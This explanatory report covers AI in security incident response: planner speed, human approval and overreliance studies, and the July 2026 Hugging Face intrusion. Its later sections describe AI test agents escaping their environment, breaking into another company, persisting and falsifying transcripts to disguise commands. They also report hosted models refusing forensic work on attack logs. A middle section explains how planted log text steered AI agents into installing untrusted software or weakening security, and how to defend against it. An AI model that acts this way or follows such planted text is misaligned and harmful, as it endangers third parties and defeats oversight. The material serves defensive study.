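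| Attack | Their planner | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 89 min | 41 min |
| Experienced | 120 min | 112 min |
| Expert | 127 min | 135 min |

The slower planner does slightly better on the hardest attack. Its advantage could be larger on a live network, because a failed attempt there can also break something.

The measured time leaves out several stages. The tests begin with the alerts already in hand and the replica already built. The published list of what planning time covers includes writing, testing and resetting the twin, but not reconstructing and replaying the attack. The tests also don't include approving commands, copying a large disk or restoring a company's data.

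A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives a rough idea of the approval delay. When a person reviewed every alert, the median time to contain an attack was 28.7 minutes. Acting automatically on confident verdicts cut this to 8.9 minutes, but contained only 17 of 73 attacks, compared with 32 under human review. If approval takes about 29 minutes and replaying the novice attack takes 15 (five steps at three minutes each), the 80 minutes of planning and execution become a little over two hours, of which the commands themselves take 43.5 seconds.

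The wholesaler's recovery took almost nine days, so a planner that took 107 minutes to avoid one wasted day would be well worth using there. The same planner would be far too slow for containment, because criminals reach a second machine after 29 minutes on average.

The February planner took about 20 minutes to plan five actions on one graphics processor, which Gao and colleagues call its main limitation. It acts as it plans, so the first action does not have to wait for the full plan. The first decision requires simulating all five actions, and each later decision requires simulating one fewer, so the first takes about a third of the total time, or nearly seven minutes. Defender isolated the machine at QNET in just over two minutes.

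More hardware would shorten planning, because the simulations can run in parallel. The 33-component planner simulates four recoveries per decision. With four processors and four copies of the twin, planning time could fall to a quarter at best, or 20 to 27 minutes. Containment would still need a faster method, such as a fixed rule that isolates the machine while the planner works on the rest.

### Thirteen seconds to choose a restart

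A model's thinking time is easier to measure when the repair itself is quick. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) tested AI agents on microservices, the small programs that together make up a large web application. The incidents were technical faults, not attacks. Kubernetes, widely used software for running such programs, restarts a failed one automatically, so the agents had to beat a restart that involves no model reasoning.

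Three agents based on GPT-4 took turns. Diagnosis took 5.2 seconds, planning 4.8 and checking 3.1, or about 13 in all. For services that receive outside traffic, automatic recovery took 75.1 seconds because Kubernetes was slow to detect the fault, and the agents took 73.4 seconds, about 2% less. For other services, automatic recovery took about 10 seconds and the agents about 23.

Bindschaedler thinks smaller models or better preparation could cut the 13 seconds substantially. If they fell to 3, the agents would recover the outward-facing services in about 63 seconds, 16% faster than Kubernetes. On the other services, the agents would still take 13 seconds, compared with 10 for Kubernetes. Even a much faster model cannot save time on a fault that an automatic restart already fixes immediately.

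He presents safety as the main benefit. When agents could use any administration tool, they made the service worse in 90% of 30 incidents. Agents limited to seven kinds of action, which a small trusted program checked before carrying out, did no such harm in the live tests.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) reports that a security system takes a median of 6.33 seconds from start to finish, including the language model's time. The language model only writes an account of the incident, which takes 3.78 seconds. A small trained program chooses the action in 0.04 seconds. Everything except the writing takes 2.5 seconds, so such a system could act before writing the account.

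### When a test is worth the wait

Each check delays the response, so a planner should test a command only when the average time lost to mistakes would be longer than the test. Suppose a test in the twin takes three minutes and 15% of commands are wrong. If a wrong command takes ten minutes to correct, acting without a test loses 1.5 minutes on average, which is less than the test takes. If a wrong command erases a disk and sets recovery back a day, acting without a test loses 216 minutes on average. A planner can therefore usually isolate a machine without testing the command, but it should test a command to wipe one.

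In *Gather or Act*, Ruzbahani (2026) studied this choice in a simulated chemical plant, again with faults instead of attacks. A group of sensor readings freezes because either a network link or an electronic module has failed. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes, and replacing the module takes about an hour. Tracing the link takes two minutes and shows which one failed. If the link has a 70% chance of being the cause, repairing it at once wastes 40 minutes in three cases out of ten, or 12 minutes on average, so tracing first seems clearly better.

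Gathering evidence first was best in only 15.5% of the ambiguous decisions in the ordinary set of incidents. In a second set with more high-stakes cases, the share was 23%, rising to 33.1% where the plant had no backup channel. A backup channel makes a separate test less valuable because switching to it may fix the fault and also shows where the fault is. If the readings return, the link was at fault, and if they stay frozen, the module was.

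Isolating a suspect computer can work the same way. If the strange logins elsewhere stop, the attacker was probably working from that machine, and if they continue, the attacker has another way in. The inference is less certain than in the plant, because an attacker who notices the isolation can deliberately stop the logins. Ruzbahani's method assumes that the evidence does not adapt to the defender.

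## People and AI sharing the operator's job: a live study and an experiment with forged logs

The tests of the planners by Gao, Li and their colleagues left out the time a person needs to approve commands. Hammar wants an operator to check each suggestion, while Microsoft's Defender isolated a machine at QNET without human approval. How a company divides this work between people and AI determines how much delay a person adds and which mistakes that person can prevent.

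### Four ways to divide the job

Suppose software at the furniture wholesaler decides at 06:02 that the alert is real and that the network should be shut down. The administrator needs 10 minutes to answer the phone, 5 to check the evidence and 15 to reach the switch. Under the veto arrangement, the software waits 5 minutes for an objection before it acts.

| Arrangement | Delay the person adds | Network down at | Errors the person can catch |
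|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises, person acts | answering, checking and doing the work | 06:32 | wrong advice, and anything the AI missed if the person also investigates |
| Person approves each action | answering and checking, for every request | 06:17 | wrong actions, but rarely missing ones |
| Person can veto | a fixed waiting period | 06:07 | wrong actions, if somebody looks in time |
| AI acts alone | none | 06:02 | none beforehand, though the person can undo some actions |

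In the original story, the attacker entered the account server at 07:00, so all four arrangements would have been fast enough. If the attacker had been ready at 06:10, only the veto and full automation would have acted in time.

Approval and veto differ most when nobody answers. If the administrator sleeps through the call, a system that needs approval does not act and the attack continues, while a system that allows a veto acts once the veto period ends. At a company with nobody on duty at night, a system with a veto is therefore fully automated during those hours, with a short delay.

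*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that people make when working with automation: following wrong advice (commission) and missing a problem because the tool did not flag it (omission). An approver can prevent errors of commission by refusing a request. But approval does little against errors of omission, because the approver gets no request about a compromised computer that the AI overlooked.

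A team can also change how it shares work with an AI without deciding to. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* describes a trial in which analysts at first verified every suggestion from an assistant called CyberAlly. As the assistant proved accurate, they began stepping in only when they thought it necessary.

### Microsoft's study of companies using its assistant

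*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared companies that had started using Security Copilot, Microsoft's language-model assistant, with companies that had not. The assistant summarises incidents, suggests responses, explains suspicious scripts and turns plain-language questions into log searches. The analyst still decides and acts. All three researchers worked for Microsoft.

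The researchers used Defender's records for 180 days from 3 March 2024. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each organisation was to adopt the assistant, based on factors such as its industry, country and Microsoft security licences. They then paired each adopter with the non-adopter whose estimate was closest, which gave 89 adopters, 88 non-adopters and 95,522 incidents. They compared the change in resolution time among adopters with the change among non-adopters, which cancels out any trend that affects both groups equally.

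| Time since adoption | Reduction in time to resolution | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| first month | −3% (slower) | 0.82 |
| second month | 13% | 0.40 |
| third month onwards | 30% | 0.049 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the last result is below that threshold, and only slightly. The published standard error implies that the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to about half. Other versions of the calculation gave reductions between 23% and 34%, but most of their p-values were above 0.05.

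Adopters had averaged 58 minutes per incident before they started, so a 30% reduction saves about 17 minutes. These times run from when an analyst opened the incident to when somebody marked it resolved. They exclude time in the queue and any incident that took more than 12 hours, such as the wholesaler's.

Bono and colleagues list reasons why the study may overstate the effect. A company may buy the assistant because its security team has just received a bigger budget, which may also pay for more analysts, other software and training. Companies that expect the largest benefit are also the most likely to buy, so others might gain less even if the assistant caused the whole reduction. The study also included only adopters that had run the assistant at least 200 times, which leaves out companies that tried it and gave up.

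A team can also resolve incidents faster by checking them less carefully. Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this in *Generative AI in Live Operations* with a follow-up that found fewer reopened incidents among users of generative AI. The follow-up was also observational, and counting reopened incidents misses attacks that nobody notices.

In its marketing, Microsoft now omits the caveats and presents the 30% as a demonstrated reduction. It also says the reduction minimises attackers' dwell time, which the 2024 study did not measure.

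### Planted mistakes in a controlled trial

A randomised trial avoids the bias that arises when organisations that buy a tool differ from those that don't. Casoria and colleagues cite one in which analysts with an assistant worked 22% to 26% faster, while experts were about 26% slower on a response task. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports larger gains in simulated investigations, where analysts with an AI product finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote the report with Dropzone AI, which makes the product.

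Neither result shows what analysts do when the AI is wrong. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this with 167 professional analysts, who were paid for speed and accuracy. Each classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious as either malicious or harmless. One group worked without AI, one saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and one worked through a queue without knowing that the agent had sorted it. Each queue included two planted mistakes, a harmless email that the agent labelled malicious and a malicious email that it labelled harmless.

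| Email and the agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| harmless, wrongly labelled malicious | 54% got it wrong | 48% got it wrong |
| malicious, wrongly labelled harmless | 46% got it wrong | 17% got it wrong |
| harmless, correctly labelled harmless | 14% got it wrong | 35% got it wrong |

Analysts did not simply accept the agent's warnings, since the difference in the first row could be chance. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the group without AI. But they were less careful when the agent labelled an email safe, and missed nearly three times as many of the attacks it had mislabelled.

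Bono concludes that analysts should not review the agent's "harmless" verdicts, because analysts mostly agree with them. In the best case, in which the agent made no mistakes, analysts who skipped this review found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. With an agent that was right 80% of the time and more malicious emails in the queue, they found 3.1 times as many.

Suppose staff report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent labels 880 harmless, including 24 of the malicious ones. At his error rates, analysts who review those 880 emails and see the agent's verdicts would catch about 13 of the 24. At a minute per email, that is over an hour of work for each one caught. Analysts who did not see the verdicts would catch about 20, but they would also wrongly flag about 300 harmless emails, compared with about 120 for analysts who did.

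An hour is little time to spend if the email would have led to a theft like that of the bookkeeper's password, but a lot if the recipient would have ignored it. The trial also does not rule out a loss of protection. With the 80% agent and no review of its all-clears, analysts found 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the group without AI. Adjusting for experience reduced the gap to four percentage points, which could be due to chance. Bono expects later versions of the agent to be more accurate.

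### Four months of tickets at a university

The best recent evidence from daily work comes from the security operations center of a large university. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 months of fieldwork there, during which two doctoral students worked as analysts and built an AI assistant called the Companion. It could search logs and look up addresses but could not change anything. From the end of April 2026, six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts they chose.

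Analysts reused at least part of the Companion's text in 91% of their final reports. They agreed with its verdict in 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%. In the other 34 cases they deleted the action it had proposed and recommended none. They never added an action or made one stronger. In almost a third of the cases, a program that carried out every recommendation automatically would have taken an action that the analysts thought unnecessary.

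Many of the disagreements arose because the analysts knew facts that were not in any log. The Companion called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were the same alert, about a Cloudflare service that makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. This might deserve attention on a company network, but the analysts knew that students at this university often do it on their own devices.

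In the first four weeks, the analysts ran only three alerts through the Companion because they did not trust text that a model might have invented. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the original pages, which let an analyst confirm a finding at a glance instead of repeating the search. Use rose to almost half of all tickets in the last four weeks.

It is harder to say whether the analysts checked carefully. They filed the Companion's text unchanged in 35 cases. In 26 cases they deleted its statement that it was unsure, so a colleague reading the report later would not see that. In one case the Companion invented an internet address that matched the pattern in the alert, and an analyst found out only by asking where it came from. Nobody re-examined the alerts independently, so the number of errors that got through is unknown.

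The three main users closed alerts in median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes and estimated that they saved 30% to 50% of their time. There was no control group, and the manual times are the analysts' own estimates. Across all 108 alerts, the time from loading an alert to closing it ranged from 2.2 minutes to about five days. The long times came from alerts that waited through a handover or the end of a shift. Requests for approval could wait in the same way, so a company that measures its approval delay should look at the slowest requests as well as the median.

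### How checking turns into habit

The university analysts were using an unofficial tool at their own risk, and Banstola and colleagues expect that this made them cautious. Management approval might make them less cautious. One analyst already said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations and asked them to rate five risks of language models. Over-reliance ranked highest in almost every interview. One SOC manager said it develops when people see that the model works well in everyday use, start to use it for security, skip one review because that is easier, and then skip more, until the model makes decisions without anyone having agreed to it. A few practitioners admitted that they do not always verify the output.

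The interviewees also feared losing their skills. One analyst compared it to map reading, which few people can still do, and predicted a generation of analysts who could not work without a language model. The interviews did not measure skill, so this prediction is untested. But a SOC must be able to work without its AI when the system is offline or refuses forensic work. AI models refused such work during the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

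Experiments outside security show more precisely when people stop checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a trial in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public.

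*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people who receive an AI recommendation require less evidence before they decide, even when their overall accuracy stays the same, and that experts can be affected too. An operator who requires less evidence before approving containment actions would approve more shutdowns on weak evidence.

One way to reduce over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. This takes time because the person has to do the work first. *ContextBuddy* (2025) adds that delaying the recommendation can lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice. Its tool shows evidence for and against each explanation of an alert without recommending one.

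### Logs that an outsider can write to

An attacker can cause an AI to make mistakes, though none was behind its mistakes in the phishing trial or at the university. Many of the practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues raised this risk unprompted. When a request fails, many systems log part of what the visitor sent, so a stranger can put text into a company's logs without breaking in. An AI that reads those logs to find the cause of a fault will read the stranger's text too.

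Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether such text could steer the AI's remedy. "AIOps" is short for AI for IT operations, software that diagnoses and repairs faults in computer systems. Their attacker had no login or inside knowledge and could reach only the public part of a website. The planted text gave a false cause for a fault and a harmful remedy to match. The attacker also produced enough errors to set off an alert, so that the AI would investigate.

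The researchers used three test applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site), two AI agents and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker had one of three goals: to get the AI to install software from an untrusted source, return to a version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations of application, agent, model and goal five times, for a total of 180 trials. In about 90% of the trials, the AI proposed the attacker's remedy.

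| Condition | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| social network | 97% |
| shop | 92% |
| hotel booking site | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |

The hotel site was the hardest target because its records distorted the planted text. The attacks failed more often against GPT-4.1 than against the older GPT-4o. Both are now well behind the best models, so the attacks could succeed much less often against a current model. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

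In a comparison on the social network with GPT-4o, plain commands telling the AI to drop its task and obey the attacker failed every time, and in more than half of the attempts the AI recognised an attack. The false explanation worked because it looked like help with the task the AI already had. For the same reason, it consistently got past software that detects malicious instructions.

Pasquini and colleagues also propose a defence that removes outsiders' text from the logs before the AI reads them. Before the AI goes into service, the defender sends harmless marker text to every public part of the system and notes where it appears in the logs. A language model then writes a template for each affected type of entry, and a program uses these templates to replace outsiders' text with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the AI can still tell when two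 entries concern the same user. People can still read the original logs.

With this defence, none of the repeated attacks succeeded, and the AI repaired faults about as well as before. The defence fails if the defender overlooks a place where outsiders' text can appear, or if a log has no regular structure for a template to match. It also does not protect against an attacker who tampers with the AI's tools or another source the AI reads.

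The method would be harder to use against intruders than against technical faults, because it depends on outsiders' text being of little use for finding the cause of a problem. The researchers confirmed this for IT faults, but in an attack that text may be the evidence. The wholesaler's responders need the real address behind a suspicious login to check it against lists of known attackers. A separate program could do the check and pass only the result to the AI, but it would be another component to build. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI systems in SOCs but have not tested it there.

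### Who would notice a forged log

The experiment had no human approvers. In principle, a human approver has an advantage, because an attacker who can write to the logs cannot change what the approver already knows or hears from colleagues. Suppose forged entries at the wholesaler blame slow logins on the backup software and suggest installing an older version. The administrator may remember that the backups ran normally on Friday, or can ask the supplier whether the software has that problem.

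The same kind of knowledge settled the alerts at the university. Thurner and colleagues give another example, in which a language model repeatedly flagged a company's nightly backups as data theft. Large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who does not know the backup schedule. In both cases the organization could have written down the missing fact for the AI, but it cannot list every such fact in advance.

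An approver who reads only the AI's summary loses this advantage and repeats the AI's mistake, because the summary is based on the forged logs. The summary may even be more convincing than the logs. Pasquini and colleagues found that the AI often added true details to the false explanation that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the software in use. Screenshots would not help either, because they would show the same forged log entries.

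Time pressure and inexperience make people more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba and Nath, 2026) describes police officers who reach the scene of a cyberattack with little technical training and must decide within minutes whether to disconnect a machine. Turning it off can erase the keys needed to decrypt its files, and official advisories disagree on whether to shut it down at once or isolate it first. These officers have little basis for rejecting a wrong suggestion that is stated confidently.

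A useful approval step therefore has to require information from outside the logs. For example, the request could name the person responsible for the affected system, and the approver would have to call them. The call might take ten minutes, which would be reasonable before installing software but too long before isolating a laptop.

### Which actions should need approval

Bono wants to remove human review from one decision, the all-clear for emails that the agent judges harmless. Some practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues would go further. The head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees considers automation essential because of the number of alerts. The company already uses a language model to automate parts of its response, for example when one account logs in from two distant places within an impossibly short time. An analyst argued that acting late is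 riskier than acting wrongly, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

Evidence on how well models sort alerts is mixed. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly sorted 96 of 100 alerts and recognised all 50 real attacks among them, but in a second set it recognised four out of five attacks. GPT-5 did better overall. The sets were small and came from public datasets, which the models may have seen in training.

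A harder simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* included reorganisations, holidays and faint signs of attack. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it an attack. Closing those alerts removed between 12 and 17 of the 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue, so a person who approves actions would never have heard of them.

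Most of the interviewed practitioners wanted to keep a person in the decision, as Hammar does. One analyst called automated responses too risky. A security engineer insisted that an analyst should review the AI's assessment and saw no case yet for fully automated handling. A second head of security was concerned about accountability, saying that a customer whose files ransomware has encrypted will want to know who was responsible and will not accept that a language model made the mistake.

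Both sides can be right about different actions. Approval, like a test in a replica, is worth its delay only if the mistakes it prevents would cost more time. But a person stops only some of the wrong actions. If each minute of delay costs one minute of recovery, approval therefore saves time overall when

chance that the action is wrong × share of wrong actions the person stops × time lost to a wrong action > approval delay

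Suppose approval takes 29 minutes. If 1% of laptop isolations are wrong and each mistake wastes an hour, even a perfect approver saves an average of only 36 seconds per isolation, so the software should act alone. If 15% of commands to wipe a server are wrong and each mistake wastes a day, an approver who stops 54% of the mistakes saves an average of nearly two hours per command. The 54% is the share of wrong all-clears that Bono's analysts caught. If habit reduces the share to 10%, approval saves 22 minutes but takes 29, so the company would recover faster without it.

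Forged logs can raise the error rate, the first number in the formula. An attacker who can plant a false cause can make a rare mistake likely, and will aim for whichever action does the most damage. An error rate measured in ordinary weeks is therefore a poor guide for actions that an intruder would want, such as installing software, returning to an old version or turning off a protection. These actions are also rarely urgent in the first minutes of an attack, so a company can delay them until someone confirms them by phone.

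## An intrusion run by AI agents: Hugging Face, July 2026

A person must learn of an attack before they can approve or veto a response. That step went wrong in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems, including most of a weekend, before the security team cut them off.

The agents ran on OpenAI models, which OpenAI was testing for hacking skill with some safeguards turned off. They escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test. No person directed their individual steps.

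### The defenders' clock

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and 14:14 on Monday 13 July. The security companies Recorded Future, in *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*, and Kaspersky, in *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, treat this whole period as an attack on Hugging Face's own systems.

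OpenAI's technical report of 26 August corrects this and dates the first leak from a Hugging Face server to Saturday 11 July. The agents had spent the previous two days preparing a base on a poorly protected server elsewhere and looking for a way in. The times below come from OpenAI's report and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a detailed summary of the July timeline.

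| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since first leak |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 02:28 | first recovered action, outside Hugging Face | |
| Saturday 04:38 | a Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | 0 |
| Saturday 16:07 | agents run their first command on a server | 11 h 29 min |
| Saturday 19:53 | agents control a whole machine | 15 h 15 min |
| Saturday 22:43 | one stolen credential gives administrator rights in several internal clusters | 18 h 5 min |
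| Monday 00:50 | agents download private source code | 44 h 12 min |
| Monday 14:14 | last recovered action, after the security team cut network access | 57 h 36 min |

OpenAI reports that the agents went from their first command to wide control in "under 13 hours", longer than the six and a half hours in the table. OpenAI probably counted until the agents had used their new rights in several clusters (groups of machines that software manages together), while noze counted until they obtained the credential.

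Of the recovered actions, 11,569 (66%) took place on Saturday and Sunday, and another 28% on Thursday and Friday, before the first leak. These counts are minimums because responders rebuilt the list of actions largely from logs on the one outside server that the agents used as a base.

Hugging Face described a single agent. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 700 participating agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on the same day as OpenAI's report. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt for the research group Redwood Research. They found that many of the agents' runs ended early on Sunday, but could not establish why. This probably explains part of Sunday's drop in activity, so the defenders should not get all the credit. The Swedish cyber-range researchers briefly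 made that mistake when their attack tool stopped working.

Hugging Face was not slow by the usual measures. Even the whole intrusion lasted less than two and a half days, compared with a median dwell time of 14 days among Mandiant's clients. The agents were slower at first than many criminals. They had commands running on several servers by 17:58 on Saturday, almost two hours after the first command, while CrowdStrike's average time to reach a second machine is 29 minutes.

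### Signals that did not wake anybody

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits AI with finding the attack. The company uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise in its telemetry, and says connecting several of those warnings exposed the intrusion.

The later timeline is more self-critical. According to noze, several security tools produced signals, but their severity stayed too low and they were not connected while the attack was running. Recorded Future and Kaspersky, describing the same document, say the AI system did connect the signals, but its finding was not ranked critical enough to wake the response team in time.

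These accounts are consistent if the software connected the signals but rated the result's severity too low. AI did detect the attack, as Hugging Face says, but this did not lead to prompt containment. The 16 July disclosure omits the delay and does not give the time of detection, so it is unclear how many of the 57 hours passed before the software connected the signals.

Connecting signals matters because each one may be weak. Suppose an intrusion is under way on one day in a thousand, and eight signals arrive, each three times as likely during an intrusion as on a normal day. If four tools receive two signals each, the chance of an intrusion based on any one tool's signals is about 0.9%. Based on all eight, it is 87%, provided the signals are independent.

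Whether to wake somebody depends on how much time each kind of mistake would waste, as well as on the probability of an intrusion. Suppose a false alarm at night wastes two hours of a responder's time, and leaving a real intrusion until Monday adds 200 hours of repair work. The formula used earlier for isolating a server then gives a threshold of 2/202, so waking the responder is justified when the probability of an intrusion is above about 1%.

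But at that threshold there could be 99 false alarms for each real one. With one intrusion a year, that is about two false alarms a week. Responders who get used to them may start to ignore the phone, so a company has reason to set the threshold higher and to improve the signals.

Hugging Face's systems had also blocked many of the agents' attempts over several days, but the agents kept trying until an attempt succeeded. Kaspersky points out that monitoring software often logs blocked attempts as routine because the defence worked. It recommends raising their priority automatically when their number jumps. It also recommends an alert whenever an internal machine's credential appears on an outside machine, which happened here and rarely has an innocent explanation.

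In its disclosure, Hugging Face says it has improved its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This would prevent weekend delays for findings rated high-severity. The July finding was not rated that way, so the change will help in a similar case only if the company has also corrected how its software rates findings.

### Cutting the agents off

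Hugging Face fixed the two flaws in its dataset processing that the agents had used to get in. It removed the agents' programs from the affected clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines, cancelled and replaced the stolen credentials, and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It also tightened its rules on which programs can start in a cluster.

The disclosure does not give the number of machines the team rebuilt. OpenAI counts 41 dataset-processing workers on which the agents ran commands, but several workers can share a machine. noze reports that the agents kept self-restarting programs on eleven machines. Cleaning these one by one would have been risky, because a single remaining program would be enough for the agents to continue. If each cleaning had a 95% chance of success, all eleven machines would be clean only 57% of the time. Rebuilding a machine from a trusted copy avoids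 the search for hidden programs.

Replacing credentials was harder because the agents had copied a key that Hugging Face's systems use to sign identity tokens. With that key they could make their own valid tokens, so cancelling every stolen token would not have kept them out while the key still worked.

Cutting the network connection stopped the agents from reaching the internal clusters, but some of the stolen credentials gave access to services that anyone can reach over the internet. According to OpenAI, these services included cloud accounts and Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. Neither company reports that the agents read the responders' messages, but a criminal with the same access could have.

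The team also retrieved the agents' logs from the outside server the agents used as a base. The published reconstruction relies heavily on those logs, which the server's owner could easily have destroyed by wiping the machine. In this case, preserving evidence from outside the company's network was worth the effort because it showed what the agents had done with what they took.

The damage was limited. The agents reached customer content in only five datasets, which appear to hold challenges and solutions for hacking tests. They had permission to change source code and opened a draft change, but nobody merged it, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the software packages it publishes. They also read an internal database without changing it, and noze reports that network records rule out a bulk copy.

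### Hosted models refused the evidence

Hugging Face ran its own AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the attacking agents had done. These agents rebuilt the sequence of the attack, listed indicators of compromise, traced which credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

That is the company's own estimate, but it is plausible. One person spending a minute on each of 17,600 actions would need 293 hours, or about 37 working days, and a team of five would need more than a week. However, the software did only part of the job in hours. The full timeline appeared two weeks after the last action, with four authors and, by noze's count, more than 130 other signatories.

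The team first tried hosted models, which run on the provider's computers and are used over the internet. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the models at first. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. According to noze, the filters treated analyzing an attack program the same as launching one.

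Some of these refusals were a known side effect. In a statement quoted by The Stack, from 30 June, when Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models again, the company said it had deliberately set its filters to stop some requests that were probably harmless, and that a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Logs full of attack commands do not look safe, so filters set this way can block harmless requests that contain them.

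Loosening the filter would also help criminals, since they could pose as responders. Suppose that of 1,000 requests containing attack code, 990 come from defenders and researchers and 10 from criminals. Blocking all of them makes sense only if helping one criminal does at least 99 times as much harm as obstructing one defender. That may be true when the defender is a researcher who can wait, but it is less likely when the defender is a company with an intruder in its network.

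A provider could verify security teams in advance and relax its filters for them, but a company that had not signed up before an attack would probably lose hours waiting to be verified. Hugging Face instead switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The team ran a compressed version on its own machines, which kept the attack data, including live credentials, inside the company.

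Hugging Face advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident. It says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and that it is sharing its experience with the providers. A small firm like the furniture wholesaler doesn't need its own graphics processors, but it could ask its outside SOC which model the analysts would use if their usual one refused.

A local model does not remove the risk of forged evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agent transcripts they examined at OpenAI contained small falsifications that disguised the command the agent ran. Hugging Face compared the agents' logs with records from its own platform. This is a sensible check because the records come from different sources, but it works only for actions that leave a trace in both.

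### Finding a quarter of the stolen secrets

The agents scrambled the secrets they took, such as passwords and access keys, before sending them out. According to noze, a plain search of Hugging Face's logs recovered only 25% of them. The team recovered four times as many after it reproduced the key the agents had used to scramble them and used GLM-5.2 to decode them.

If the responders had relied on the plain search when they evicted the agents, the agents would still have had three quarters of those secrets. Suppose an attacker has stolen 40 credentials and the responders find and replace 10. If each of the other 30 has an independent 5% chance of still opening a useful way in, the attacker has a 79% chance of returning. The responders would have good reason to think they had finished, because their list would look complete.

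The safer approach is to replace every secret that a compromised machine could have read, whether or not the logs show that anyone took it. Kaspersky reports that a single stored object at Hugging Face held 136 keys. Once an intruder can open that object, responders should replace all 136 without waiting to find each one in the logs. Hugging Face also replaced further secrets as a precaution. Replacing more secrets takes more work and can break services that still use the old ones, as happened at Cloudflare in March 2025.

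The secrets had also reached places outside the agents' control. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, describes two public storage areas on Hugging Face that the agents had used. The company's software had copied 510 files from them, covering about eight and a half hours from Saturday afternoon. The files contained working credentials, which anybody who looked there during the attack could have taken. Evicting the agents would not have stopped a criminal from using copied credentials.

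One of those credentials gave access to a cloud account and expired shortly after midnight, about six hours after it was issued. Another gave access to a database and had no expiry date, so it would work until somebody replaced it. The short-lived credential was useless to anyone who found it on Monday, even if no responder knew it had been exposed. Expiry does not stop an attacker who uses a credential immediately, but it reduces the number of credentials that responders must find and replace. HiddenLayer reported its findings and says the exposure has since been dealt with.

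### OpenAI's slower response

Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI could have stopped it by ending the test, and had several chances to do so before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date (UTC) | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 26 May | agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices such access around this time |
| 27 June | a monitoring tool detects agents probing the network, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
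| 5–6 July | after an outage, responders rebuild the affected service and cancel credentials |
| 7 July | hacking tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | agents reach the internet again |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | a tool raises an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | responders begin stopping the tests |
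| 20 July | the two companies connect the incidents |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the first leak at Hugging Face. Responders correctly traced the activity to the hacking test and saw that the agents were using an internal service to communicate and to move through the network. But knowing that the activity came from a test seems to have reassured them. Analysts normally close a ticket when they learn that a strange program belongs to a colleague's test, and here that habit let the agents continue.

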